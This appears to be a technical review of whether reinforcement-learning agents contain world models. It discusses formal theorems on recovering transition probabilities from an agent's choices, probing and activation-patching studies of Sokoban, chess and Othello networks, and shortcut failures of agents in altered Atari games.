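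This would happen with the goals used in the proof. If an event has a probability of 0.01, the chance that it never happens in 25 attempts is 0.99²⁵, or 78%. The optimal agent therefore always chooses "at most 0", as it would for any probability below about 0.027, including zero. Reducing the possible error to 0.001, a tenth of the true probability, would require a goal depth of about 19,800. An agent could be very capable by the theorem's standard and still have learned almost nothing about rare events, including dangerous ones like falling down the stairs.

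Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents at each of several amounts of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps. The agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them.

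The method still worked well on average. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals up to depth 10 and 0.034 with goals up to depth 50. Increasing the depth to 600 only reduced it to 0.031. For agents with 500 steps, the error fell from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.155 at depth 600.

The errors probably level off because the method has by then recovered what the agent learned, including its mistakes. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so after 10,000 steps an agent has tried each one 100 times on average. An estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

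But the researchers built these agents around explicit world models. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an existing model from an agent's choices alone, but not that training produces world models. A test on model-free agents would be more informative.

### Agents with only one goal

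An agent that only has to achieve goals at the next step doesn't need a world model, even if it is optimal. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices put no limit on any individual transition probability. The agent only needs to know which action is best. If pushing the door opens it 30% of the time and pulling opens it 20%, the optimal robot pushes. It would also push if the figures were 90% and 80%.

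The theorem also doesn't apply to a policy trained for a single task, such as catching. A fielder who catches a thousand different fly balls has handled a thousand starting states but pursued only one goal, and he can do this with OAC, without predicting anything. The theorem would become relevant if he could also meet other goals on request, such as letting the ball land one metre to his left or reaching the landing point two seconds early. OAC would need a new modification for each. If he could meet enough such goals, we could work out from his choices how balls fly.

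Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much the optimal policy for a single task reveals. Suppose an environment has 20 states and 5 actions, and we start out knowing nothing about its transition probabilities. There are 5²⁰ policies that assign one action to each state. Harwood and colleagues prove that each of them is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which one is optimal therefore provides:

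log₂(5²⁰) = 20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46 bits

This holds for any reward that varies from state to state. But the environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy provides only about a fortieth of a bit of information about each. An optimal policy for one task must therefore reflect something about its environment, but much less than an agent would need to predict what its actions will do.

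### Containing a model and using it

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The observer works out the probabilities from the agent's choices, much as we could work out a bookmaker's odds from the bets they accept. The agent itself might never calculate a probability or predict a state. In the title of a later version of the paper, general agents "contain" world models instead of "need" them, which is closer to what the theorem proves.

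A lookup table could pass the observer's test. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, including zeros. For each probability, the table would list 26 first moves, one for every value of k from 0 to 25. Its 52,000 entries would cover every question about 25 attempts. The table would contain a world model in the theorem's sense, although it would store only choices.

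A table that covered every goal would be far too large to build, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A real agent that handled them all would have to calculate its choices, and storing the transition probabilities is an obvious way to do that. This efficiency argument is a good reason to expect such an agent to have and use a world model, but it is not part of the theorem.

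The theorem shows only that a general agent's policy must encode the environment's dynamics. A model-free agent's policy may encode them, so the theorem doesn't establish Richens and colleagues' further conclusion that there is no "model-free path" to general agents.

Harwood and colleagues object that the goals in the proof are unnatural, and that achieving them amounts to modelling the individual transition probabilities. This seems largely right. People don't ordinarily want a door to open at most 12 times in 25 pushes, and asking an agent to choose between that goal and more than 12 openings is close to asking it for the probability that a push opens the door.

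Richens and colleagues had already defended writing goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language. They call it the natural choice for expressing instructions and safety constraints, and note that some recent agents can follow new instructions written in it. That is a good reason to use the language, but it doesn't justify these particular goals. They also point out that the proof uses only a small subset of the goals, and that other subsets would probably work.

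### Simpler goals, random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that goals with just two alternative sequences are enough. For example, the observer can ask the robot to choose between having the door open on one push and having it stay shut on several pushes in a row. If the door opens 30% of the time, the chance that it stays shut three times is 0.7³ ≈ 0.34, which is above 0.30, so the robot chooses three shut pushes over one opening. The chance that it stays shut four times is only 0.24, so the robot chooses the opening instead. From these two choices, the observer can infer that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

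Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that randomize their choices, provided that their failure rate is below one half. An agent that flips a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" succeeds half the time whatever the probability is, so the probability can't be inferred from its choices. Since the best policy can't succeed more than 100% of the time, the coin-flipper's failure rate on these goals is never above one half. An agent with a failure rate below one half must favour the likelier alternative when the difference is large enough. The guarantee is looser than for agents that don't randomize. With P = 0.5, 25 attempts and δ = 0.4, the largest possible error is 0.28 instead of 0.13.

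The theorem also holds for agents that can't fully observe their environment, even if every state looks the same to them. Cifuentes explains that after its first move, such an agent can move at random and still achieve the goals in the proof as well as any agent could. The goals have no deadline, so it will eventually reach the door and push it the required number of times by chance. The first move is the only one for which the agent needs to know which alternative is more likely.

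This also shows that goal depth is a poor measure of planning ability. Even for a goal with 51 sub-goals, the agent needs knowledge and arithmetic only for the first move, and the rest take no skill. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick. It does fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true states, because if every state looks the same to the agent, it can be optimal without knowing anything about the environment.

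### Competent in some places

Real agents are usually much better at some goals than others, but the theorem assumes a single failure rate for every goal up to depth n. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that this assumption can't hold at every depth for a suboptimal policy that chooses actions deterministically from only the goal and the present state. For any failure rate below 1, there is some sufficiently deep goal on which such a policy fails more often.

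If small errors compound, testing an agent on deeper goals eventually weakens the guarantee. For an agent that loses 1% of the best possible success rate with each sub-goal, 1 − δ is 0.99ⁿ at depth n. With P = 0.5, the largest possible error falls from 0.13 at depth 51 to 0.12 at depth 101, but then rises to 0.39 at depth 501.

Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition's probability. They certify the transition if the agent's choices fit the true probability, allowing for a chosen failure rate, even though the agent may perform very badly elsewhere. For certified transitions, the possible error is roughly proportional to 1/n, plus a term that depends on the failure rate. In one comparison at n = 100, their bound was 0.67%, while the 2025 formula gave 5.31%.

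Another experiment used a maze with 625 states. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these were placed at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed at uncertified ones. As in the 20-state experiment, the agents planned with explicit models. Certification also requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it, so it is useful for checking an agent in a simulator but not for discovering how an unfamiliar environment works.

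An observer who doesn't first check that an agent is competent in its real environment can infer the wrong model of that environment from the agent's choices. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a different environment in which the same behaviour would be good. For instance, the trained drone that kept missing hovering targets might have done well in a world where every target flees.

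### New goals and new environments

Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with the 2024 one and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp, and a light sensor responds within the same time step. An agent that knows the transition probabilities knows that the lamp and the sensor both come on after it presses the button, which is enough to plan for any goal that involves either of them. But the agent can't tell from these probabilities whether the lamp activates the sensor or the sensor activates the lamp. It would need to know this to predict what happens if someone covers the sensor.

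An agent could therefore handle every goal in the 2025 theorem and still fail under distribution shift. When researchers stopped the opponent's paddle in *Pong*, they changed the environment but kept the goal the same. Aguado and López-Moliner did the same when they made gravity 10% stronger. A fielder who could predict every ball's flight under normal gravity would still misjudge those balls unless he also knew that gravity had changed and how it affects a ball's flight.

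## What do probes find inside trained networks?

Richens and colleagues proved that a general agent's choices reveal how its environment works. Those choices don't show how the agent computes them, so researchers examine the network's activations while it runs. In agents trained by reward to play a puzzle game, they have found plans and part of a world model. Most of the other evidence comes from networks trained to imitate or predict, and it is mixed.

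### How probing works

Researchers start by choosing a *concept*, which is a fact that the network might represent, such as the column where a ball will land. They run the network many times, recording its activations and the true value of the concept. Then they train a linear probe on these records. For each possible value k of the concept, the probe has a list of weights wₖ, and it computes

score for k = wₖ · g

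where g is the list of activations. The probe's answer is the value with the highest score. If it is usually right on new examples, the activations contain the fact in an easily readable form.

The next step is to train the same kind of probe on the network's raw input, since the fact may already be easy to read there, as the landing column is in the paddle game. An untrained copy of the network with random weights provides a similar comparison, because it also transforms the input but without anything learned from training.

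A probe can do much better than both comparisons even if the network doesn't use the information, so the last step is to intervene. Researchers add the probe's weights for a false value to the activations, changing g to g + wₖ, and check whether the network behaves as it would if that value were true.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) followed all these steps in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using an agent that plays Sokoban. In this game, the player moves around an 8×8 grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

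The agent is a recurrent network called a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), trained by model-free reinforcement learning for 250 million steps. It has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board, and performs three rounds of computation, called ticks, before each move. Other researchers had found that such agents solve more levels when they get extra time before moving. This suggests planning, although a complicated set of heuristics might also benefit from more computation.

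Bush and colleagues chose two concepts that apply to each square. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. Both concepts are about the future, so they could only determine the true values after an episode had ended.

They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Accuracy would be misleading because the agent never pushes a box off most squares. If "never" were correct for 90% of squares, a probe that always predicted it would be 90% accurate. The researchers instead used the macro F1 score, which measures how well the probe identifies each of the five values and weights them equally. The probe that always predicted "never" would score only about 0.19 out of 1.

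Probes on the activations scored far higher than probes on the raw board. They used only the 32 activations at the square in question, and adding those of the eight surrounding squares barely helped. The decoded directions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, a longer route that worked replaced an obvious but blocked one. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans, though they support this claim with selected examples.

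In another test, the agent had to stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. Over these ticks, the plan that the probes decoded became a closer match to what the agent later did. Across snapshots saved during training, those with plans that were easier to decode also gained more from extra time. This correlation is weaker evidence, because many abilities improve together during training.

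For the interventions, the researchers designed levels with a short and a long route to a solution. The routes were for the agent in one type of level and for a box in the other. They designed 25 levels of each type, then rotated and reflected them to make 200. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates in percent for these interventions and for random vectors of similar size.

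| Layer changed | Agent rerouted | Agent, random vectors | Box rerouted | Box, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The agent clearly uses these representations. The interventions alone don't show that it plans, because an agent that simply followed arrows on the board would respond the same way. Stronger evidence of planning is that the network forms the representations itself, often before the agent moves, and improves them when it has more time.

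A decoded plan is also not a world model, because it predicts only where a box will go if the agent behaves as usual, not where it would go if the agent did something else. To find out whether the network can also predict the effects of other actions, we need to know how it constructs the plan.

### Inside the planner

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered another DRC agent, trained on 10×10 boards. They could read its plan without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations covering the board. Many are active on exactly the squares where a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. The researchers classified 59 as *path channels*, which hold the plan.

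Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the agent's solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

The weights connecting these channels extend the plan from square to square. If the channel for "push right" is active on a square, the weights activate it on the next square to the right, where the box would end up. Other weights extend paths backward from a target or make them turn. A wall produces negative activation, which spreads back along the path and erases it, so another route can replace it. If two routes compete for the same square, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

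These weights encode how a push changes a box's position, even for pushes that the agent considers but never makes. Taufeeque and colleagues reasonably call them part of a learned transition model. The weights are good evidence that training by reward alone can produce at least part of a world model. But the model is narrow in that it represents movements of boxes and the agent along paths, and the researchers found no prediction of the whole next board. The network tends to choose the shorter route because a short path connects to its target after fewer ticks, not because it compares lengths.

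Using this account, the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4 to stabilize long paths. This let the agent solve a 40×40 level, with 16 times the area of its training boards. They also found the same kinds of weights in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

Their results also show that a probe can find a real plan and still misidentify which activations carry it. They tried to change the agent's next action by editing either the path channels or the directions found by earlier probes. For agent movements, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time and editing the probe directions worked 20.7% of the time. For box movements, the success rates were 86.3% and 82.5%. The probes had given some weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

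### Predicting where a forager will go

Sokoban penalizes mistakes so severely that agents trained on it may be unusually likely to learn to plan. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studied agents in ForageWorld, a more open-ended game. The agent must search a 96×96 grid for food and water, avoid predators and sleep. It can see only a 9×11 window around itself, and each new life starts in a different arena. The agents explored in loops around their starting point, then travelled directly between the food patches they had found.

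Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict an agent's future positions from the activations of its recurrent network. The decoders did better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps ahead. The researchers take this as evidence of implicit planning.

But this result required more than reward. The network was also trained to report its current position relative to where it started. Without that objective, the decoders' accuracy fell to chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones.

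Knowing the current position may also be enough to predict future movement. An agent at the eastern edge can only go west, and these agents often return to their starting point. The baseline was the average distance travelled, which doesn't account for the agent's position. A better comparison would be a decoder that receives only the agent's true position. The main experiments also don't intervene on the activations, so they don't show that the agent uses the decoded information to choose its route.

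In a later summary with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) acknowledge that planning is hard to distinguish from a simple heuristic by behaviour alone. An agent walking toward food could be following a planned route or using memory to choose each step. The decoding results are consistent with both explanations.

### Looking ahead in chess

The most detailed evidence of look-ahead comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. The search program tries out possible moves, and the network learns to predict which moves the search will favour. The network is therefore trained to imitate a planner, and reward shapes it only indirectly.

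In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without its search program. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one, White gives up a knight on the square g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice, even though the rook isn't there yet.

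To test this, the researchers slightly changed each position, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the network no longer rated the winning move best. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations for one square with those from the changed position, a technique called *activation patching*. In layer 10, patching the square of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important other square had an average effect of only 0.55, excluding the destination of the first move and the square that differed in the input.

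A single connection often carries this information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting this connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5. A probe modelled on the connection identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

The network seems to work out what the rook could do from h4. Dependence on h4 alone doesn't show this, because a network that had memorized common mating patterns might also depend on that square. But some parts of the network connect squares that a particular piece could move between. When Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving the third move's square through the parts for the piece that would land there, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the parts for other pieces had little effect.

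*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that a chess network looks ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the signs were weak at that distance. The network also represented alternative lines of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one line, the network often switched to the other.

But the connection that Jenner and colleagues found was much more important when the opponent captured on the square of the first move than in other positions. This looks more like a collection of specialized routines than a general search. Cruz also found that probes could decode the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no clear effect when they weren't also squares of the player's own moves.

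Look-ahead doesn't always determine the network's move, even when it influences the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after any given layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Patching and probing showed that look-ahead was still operating in these puzzles. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

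The researchers concluded that a learned preference for safe play overrides the look-ahead. When they changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. This supports their conclusion less than it seems to, because on a general set of puzzles the same change also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. The change may simply have made the network play riskier moves, which helps in puzzles full of sacrifices. Whatever the cause, the look-ahead is clearly overridden, so researchers can find a forecast in a network, show that it affects the output, and still predict the wrong move.

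### A board that nobody showed the network

The remaining networks were trained only to predict sequences, without any reward. They show what a network can learn from prediction, but the results may not carry over to agents trained by reward.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced a network trained on lists of Othello moves, with no description of the board or rules. More than 99% of its predicted moves are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) adds that performance stays high when researchers leave large parts of the game tree out of the training data, so the network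 can't just be recalling games.

Probes can determine from the activations which discs are on which squares. The original researchers needed nonlinear probes to do this, which raised the possibility that the probes were computing part of the board state themselves. Later researchers needed only linear probes when they labelled discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how these later researchers then edited the activations so that an empty square appeared to hold one of the current player's discs. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

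In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they all learned similar features of the board.

An encoding of the current board is a state representation, but the network has to derive it from a list of moves, so it must somehow account for the discs that each move flips. Researchers can test separately whether it does this consistently, without looking at activations.

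### Good directions from an impossible map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a network can predict legal moves almost perfectly without representing the board. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

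"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two tests of whether a network has a coherent world model. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether the network recognizes continuations that are possible after one sequence but not after another that leads to a different state.

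They applied these tests to networks trained on directions through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The starting points and destinations came from real taxi rides, but the researchers generated the routes themselves. Some routes were the shortest path, some were the shortest path after random changes to street lengths, and some were random walks. The last column of the table gives the share of routes that stayed valid when the researchers replaced 10% of the network's turns with random legal ones.

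| Training routes | Legal next turn | Linear probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

When there were no detours, the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. But when two routes led to the same intersection, it usually allowed different continuations depending on the route taken. Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a street map from the routes produced by the network trained on random routes. The map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. When they instead used routes from the true map, with errors added at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

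The low distinction scores may partly result from training on shortest paths, which does little to make a network assign any probability to a legal but wasteful turn. The test counts this as a failure to recognize the street, even if the network has learned the street. This scoring problem doesn't explain the poor results with detours, where the network only had to find some valid way to the destination.

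Othello networks showed a similar pattern. Two networks looked alike on the usual measures, including a probe for the board. But the one trained on randomly generated games did well on both tests and kept making legal moves after detours, while the one trained on championship games did badly on both and failed as soon as detours began. Strong players reach only some of the legal positions, so a network can predict their games without learning how the game works in the others.

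### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network may also predict very accurately without learning why things happen. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Then they trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this as

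F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The predicted forces were inaccurate. The researchers used a program to search for formulas that fitted them, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they applied the same procedure to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

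This comparison is somewhat unfair because the formula for the force on a planet includes the planet's mass, and a record of positions contains little information about that. Light and heavy planets fall toward a star at the same rate, so a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit. But missing masses can't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance, which the network could have worked out from the positions.

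*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) distinguishes predicting what happens next, as Johannes Kepler's ellipses do, from capturing the mechanism that causes it. A network that has learned only to predict can still forecast undisturbed orbits, but it needs the mechanism when something new happens, such as a passing star pulling on the planets.

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test with Othello. They randomly assigned a 0 or 1 to each board, trained networks further on a small number of examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same answer for two games that led to the same board. Transformers, the type of network used in the earlier Othello studies, gave matching answers no more often with prior Othello training (a score of 0.703) than without it (0.708). Prior training did raise the score for the other four types of network.

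They also trained an Othello network to output the full board. Even when it got some discs wrong, the legal moves on the board it predicted often matched those on the real board. The network had recovered "enough of" the board to predict the next move, which was all its original training required.

### Two objections to probing

A probe might compute a fact itself rather than reading it from the network. Probes are trained on the right answers, so a powerful enough one could learn to derive the board from a list of moves. This is a serious objection to nonlinear probes without a good baseline. It is much weaker for the Sokoban probes, which had only 160 weights and easily beat probes on the raw board, and for the chess probe, which did badly on a random network.

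Simple probes have the opposite problem and can miss information that a network represents in a form the researchers didn't expect. Linear probes for black and white discs did poorly on an Othello network because it represented each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than by color. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a concept.

Researchers can edit a representation to test whether the network uses what a probe finds, but Richens and colleagues warn that judging world models this way risks circularity. To decide whether an edit worked, researchers must predict how a network that uses the representation would behave. They may then count the predicted behaviour as proof of the mechanism they assumed.

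The danger is greatest when many mechanisms would produce the expected behaviour. An agent that turns right after researchers strengthen an arrow pointing right might have a plan, or it might only have an activation that makes it turn right. The Othello edits are less vulnerable because the rules of the game determine which moves are legal on the altered board, and an edit that merely disturbed the network would be unlikely to produce that set. Taufeeque and colleagues' analysis is also less vulnerable, because they found the effect of each push in the network's weights as well as in its response to edits.

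### Are many local rules a world model?

Vafa and colleagues cite an analysis that describes the Othello network's computations as "bags of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model. The two descriptions may differ less than they seem to. If a player puts a disc on A4 when there is an opposing disc on B4 and one of the player's own on C4, the disc on B4 changes colour. A network could learn this as a rule that applies only to these three squares.

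Othello needs 960 such rules to determine every flip in every possible game. Each rule specifies where the player moves, one of eight directions and how many discs flip, and the board must have room for one more disc beyond the flipped discs. This gives 672 rules along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals, but 76 of them never apply because they require a move onto one of the four centre squares, which are full from the start.

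A network that had learned all 960 rules, and could apply them to its encoding of the board, would have a complete world model of Othello, even if each rule were stored in a different part of the network. If it lacked ten of them, it would have an imperfect world model that made errors only when those ten applied. For rules like these, a bag of heuristics and a world model differ in degree.

Rules that choose actions, such as "move toward the ball" and "match the opponent's height", contain no prediction of the next state, and adding more of them doesn't produce a predictor. They differ in kind from a world model, though an observer might still be able to extract a model from the choices of an agent with enough of these rules.

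Local rules can also contradict one another. The taxi networks often allowed different streets from the same intersection depending on how they had reached it, so no single map could describe their predictions. Compression scores measure this inconsistency and range from nearly complete inconsistency to none, which again suggests a difference of degree.

The clearest practical difference appears outside the training conditions. On an ordinary board, a list of 960 separate rules makes exactly the same predictions as a short program that checks each direction in turn. On a 10×10 board, the program still works, but the list has no rules for the new squares. The Sokoban agent's architecture applies the same weights at every square, so what it learned about pushing a box in one place also applied elsewhere. With stronger weights, the agent could plan on a board much larger than any it had trained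 on.

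## How do learned heuristics fail when conditions change?

The Sokoban agent could plan on a larger board, but many agents lose their skill after small changes, such as a ball of a different colour. In *Pong*, agents came to rely on a correlation that the game's programmers had created by accident. An agent can also create such correlations itself just by getting good at its task.

### How habits create false cues

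Early in training, an agent tries many actions and reaches many situations. As it improves, it settles on a few routes and sees little else. Otherwise unrelated facts may always occur together on those routes, so the agent can use one in place of the other. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits*.

Their main example is a maze with an upper and a lower path. At the left end, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It must then travel to the right end and enter the goal of the same colour. The agent earns 1 point for entering the correct goal, loses 1 point for entering the wrong one, and loses 0.1 points for each step. The agent always knows its location and can remember what it has seen, but the signal appears only at the start.

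The best policy goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then takes the shortest path to the goal. Once the agent does this every time, it is on the upper path only when the signal was green. It can then choose the right goal from its location alone, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward.

Suau and colleagues trained agents this way and then put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slide from one path to the other. An agent that remembered a green signal would still head for the green goal, but the trained agents could no longer choose correctly, and their scores dropped. The same situation was possible in the original maze, where an agent could see green and take the lower path, but the trained agents' own habits kept them from encountering it.

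The formal definition compares the average reward that follows when the agent's own policy brings it to a location with the average reward that follows when an experimenter puts it there, whatever happened before. If the two averages differ, the policy has confounded a representation that contains only the agent's location. For example, an agent that reaches the green goal by its own policy always earns 1 point, but one that an experimenter puts there earns or loses 1 point, depending on the signal.

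Reward alone can't correct the habit, because an agent that never strays onto the other path loses no reward by forgetting the signal. Suppose something pushes the agent onto that path in a fraction ε of training episodes. If it has forgotten the signal, it loses 1 point in those episodes instead of earning 1, so forgetting lowers its average reward by 2ε points per episode. If ε is 0.1, that is 0.2 points, the same as the penalty for two extra steps.

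The agents' scores during training fit this account. Agents trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's experience, at first improved both with and without ice, but their scores on the ice fell once they had committed to their routes. Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from a store of older experience, did well in both mazes. Their performance on the ice declined too when the store was cut from 100,000 steps to 10,000.

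Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze, but not in another environment, where the agent must collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. Agents there learn to act as if they always have the key by the time they get near the door. A few random moves probably don't bring them to the door without the key often enough to change this behavior.

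Suau and colleagues designed these tiny environments to produce the effect. They do not establish how common it is in realistic settings, although they cite earlier studies in which agents chose actions based on a timer, their own posture or their previous actions.

### Cues that change or disappear

Blüml and colleagues, who made *Pong*'s opponent stop moving, also edited the memory of other Atari games to create variants that should be no harder for a player who understands the game. They tested agents trained on the normal versions of 17 games. The table gives typical scores for three training algorithms before and after some of the changes.

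| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| *Breakout* | ball and paddle red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| *Freeway* | all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| *Space Invaders* | shields 1 pixel to the right | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 |
| *Fishing Derby* | fish on different sides | 32 → −90 | 41 → −98 | 34 → 27 |
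| *Star Gunner* | flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

In *Breakout*, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Recolouring the bricks barely affected the agents' play, but recolouring the ball and paddle ruined it. The PPO agent receives greyscale images, so the ball changed only in brightness. Another agent, which received images that marked where the objects were but left out their colours, scored 259 in the normal game and 256 with a red ball and paddle.

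Blüml and colleagues take such collapses as evidence that agents select the right actions for the wrong reasons. That fits *Pong*, where agents relied on the wrong object. The *Breakout* agents, however, may have been following the ball and failed to recognize it when its colour changed. Relying on the ball's brightness is still a shortcut, because the task doesn't depend on it, but correcting it would take better recognition rather than a different strategy.

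In *Freeway*, where the player helps a chicken cross a busy road, whether an agent looked robust depended on which change was tested. When the cars stood still, IMPALA did slightly better than usual, while PPO's score fell from 31 to 8. When the cars stopped at the edge of the screen, the results reversed, with PPO scoring 39 and IMPALA 11.

About 130 people also took part. After practising one game, each played it for 15 minutes and then a variant of it for another 15. People did better on the variant in 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep networks that play directly from the screen, lost more than half its advantage over random play in 10 of the 15 games.

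The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because people always played the variant last and could keep learning as they played, whereas the agents had stopped learning. But the result is good evidence that most of the variants are not harder. People did get worse at *Ms. Pac-Man* when the maze changed. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired, or that they had learned a safe route that the new maze didn't have. If the second explanation is right, people were relying on the same kind of habit as the agents.

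Agents given a list of objects instead of an image handled new colours well but often failed when the gameplay changed. Dillies and colleagues point out that listing the objects doesn't remove the correlations between them, so these agents can still learn shortcuts like the one in *Pong*.

### Rearranging *Breakout*

Kansky, Silver and colleagues used *Breakout* to test transfer long before these experiments, in *Schema Networks* (2017). They moved the paddle, put a wall in the middle of the screen or had the player juggle several balls, but they didn't change how objects moved or which events earned reward. They compared A3C, a leading model-free method at the time, with their own program, which learned the game's rules.

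Their program represents the game as a set of small cause-and-effect rules. Each rule lists conditions on an object, its neighbours and the agent's action, and predicts one change at the next step if all the conditions hold. One rule might predict that a falling ball will bounce if it touches the paddle. The program chooses its actions by working backward from a reward through the rules that could produce it. Because the rules refer to neighbouring objects rather than fixed places on the screen, they still apply when the paddle moves.

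The program transferred better than A3C to the rearranged games. Part of its advantage may have come from its input, since Kansky and colleagues assumed that a separate vision system would find and track the objects.

An agent that predicts can still fail if the new layout makes its formula wrong. Suppose we raise the paddle in the falling-ball game by two rows, so that the slow ball reaches it after two steps, in column 2. A policy that still assumes four steps predicts column 4, stays there and misses. The "follow the ball" rule doesn't assume any paddle height, so it moves the paddle from column 4 to 3 and then to 2, and catches the ball.

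*Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) later trained a separate agent on each of many *Breakout* variants and tested it on the others without further training. Scores varied enormously between pairings, so whether a *Breakout* agent transfers depends on the variant it is tested on.

### Positions that strong players never reach

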